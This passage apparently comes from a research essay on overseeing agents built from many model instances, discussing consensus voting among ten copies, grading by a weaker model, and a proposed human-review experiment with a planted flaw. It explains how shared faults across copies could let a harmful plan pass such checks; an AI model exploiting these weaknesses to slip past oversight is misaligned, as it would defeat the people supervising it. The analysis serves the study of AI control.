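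Replacing an instance with a fresh copy clears its context, which helps if a misleading message caused the fault, but not if the fault is in the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest letting an agent act only when, for example, ten instances recommend the same plan. If each instance had a 10 percent chance of recommending a particular harmful plan, and the chances were independent, all ten would recommend it only once in ten billion cases. But if a fault shared by all the copies made them recommend the plan in one case in a hundred, the plan would pass that often.

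They also suggest having a less capable model, such as GPT-4, grade the plans of a more advanced one. The grader would at least have different weights, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The shared errors described earlier were wrong answers, and it is unclear whether copies share harmful tendencies to the same degree.

The studies by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues measured how agents behaved, not how easily a person could have caught and stopped them. To test oversight directly, researchers could plant the same dangerous flaw in the plans of a modular agent and a single-instance agent. One group of people would read the modules' messages, another would read the single instance's reasoning, and the researchers would count how often each group found the flaw. Both groups would need to be given the same reading time, because a team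 of nine instances can produce far more text than anyone will read.
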